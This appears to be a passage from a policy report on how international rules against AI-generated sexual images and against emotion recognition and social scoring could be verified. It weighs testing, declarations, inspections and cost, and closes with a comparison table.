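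The lack of a fixed quantity is a serious problem, but inspectors can sometimes work without one. Nuclear safeguards also rely on probabilities, and a statement that a service breaks Rule A in fewer than 1% of requests, with 95% confidence, is precise enough to enforce. For Rule B, the lack of a fixed quantity mostly remains a problem. An inspector can count registered systems and contracts, but learns little from them about systems that someone has hidden.

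Checking Rule B also puts more confidential information at risk than checking Rule A. The testers of Rule A see only their own requests and the answers, so they need no users' data. Logs kept for Rule B might contain workers' faces or police intelligence. These logs could be checked in a neutral data centre without being shown to another government, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

Testers also keep some information secret, because a company that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. Canada's institute recommends being open about methods but withholding sensitive test data, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

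Countries may also define the offences differently. They may disagree over whether an image of someone in underwear is sexual, or whether tiredness is an emotion. In the agent tests, even annotators applying a common guide disagreed over whether some tasks were malicious at all. The Singaporean and Korean institutes reduced the problem by asking narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained a password-like access key, instead of whether it contained "sensitive information". An agreement could also reduce disputes by testing only for conduct that every member bans. This would leave out some abuse, but each state could still apply a stricter law at home.

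Cost is a weaker objection to Rule A than it seems. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* put 100 requests to a model in six languages in about two hours on one consumer computer. Good human work costs more. For the agent tests, the institutes had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools, and people then had to judge the results. France's institute suggests starting with light tests and examining more closely where they show a possible problem, which would suit an international body with hundreds of services to cover.

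Cheap computers do not solve the shortage of experienced testers. Adan and colleagues describe a fetal ultrasound study that ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but no African institution designed the study or analysed the results. To get independent checks from poorer countries, an agreement would have to fund permanent staff as well as computing time. Rule B would be expensive everywhere, because inspectors who visit one workplace learn almost nothing about the next.

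Finally, a company can change its model the day after a test. The best response is to spread tests over the year and require a new round whenever attestation shows a different fingerprint. Rules A and B should go out of date more slowly than a compute limit, because they describe harmful conduct rather than an amount of computing power. Testing methods will still need updating. When Adan and colleagues completed their study in November 2026, the institutes' network had published no joint exercise since July 2025, although Singapore and Korea had continued on their own.

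The verdicts below are inferences from the evidence in the last column.

| Check | Rule A: sexual images | Rule B: emotions and scoring | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading laws | Shows whether a ban and penalties exist | Shows the same, including any exemption for police | Experience with the 1540 matrix |
| Checking declarations | Useful if regulators report their tests and fines | Weak, because the state may be reporting on itself | Experience with nuclear and chemical declarations |
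| Comparing paired reports | Limited use, mainly to find services that rent cloud computers | Useful with a foreign supplier, useless for software the police write themselves | Experience with nuclear shipments |
| Independent measurement | Strong for public services, absent for private use of downloaded models | Can test a product but not show who uses it | Seah and colleagues and Baek and colleagues on similar tests; Harack and colleagues on context |
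| Visits | Seldom necessary, except to check hardware and logs | Potentially the best check, but costly and easy for a state to refuse | Harack and colleagues on data centres; inference for workplaces and police |
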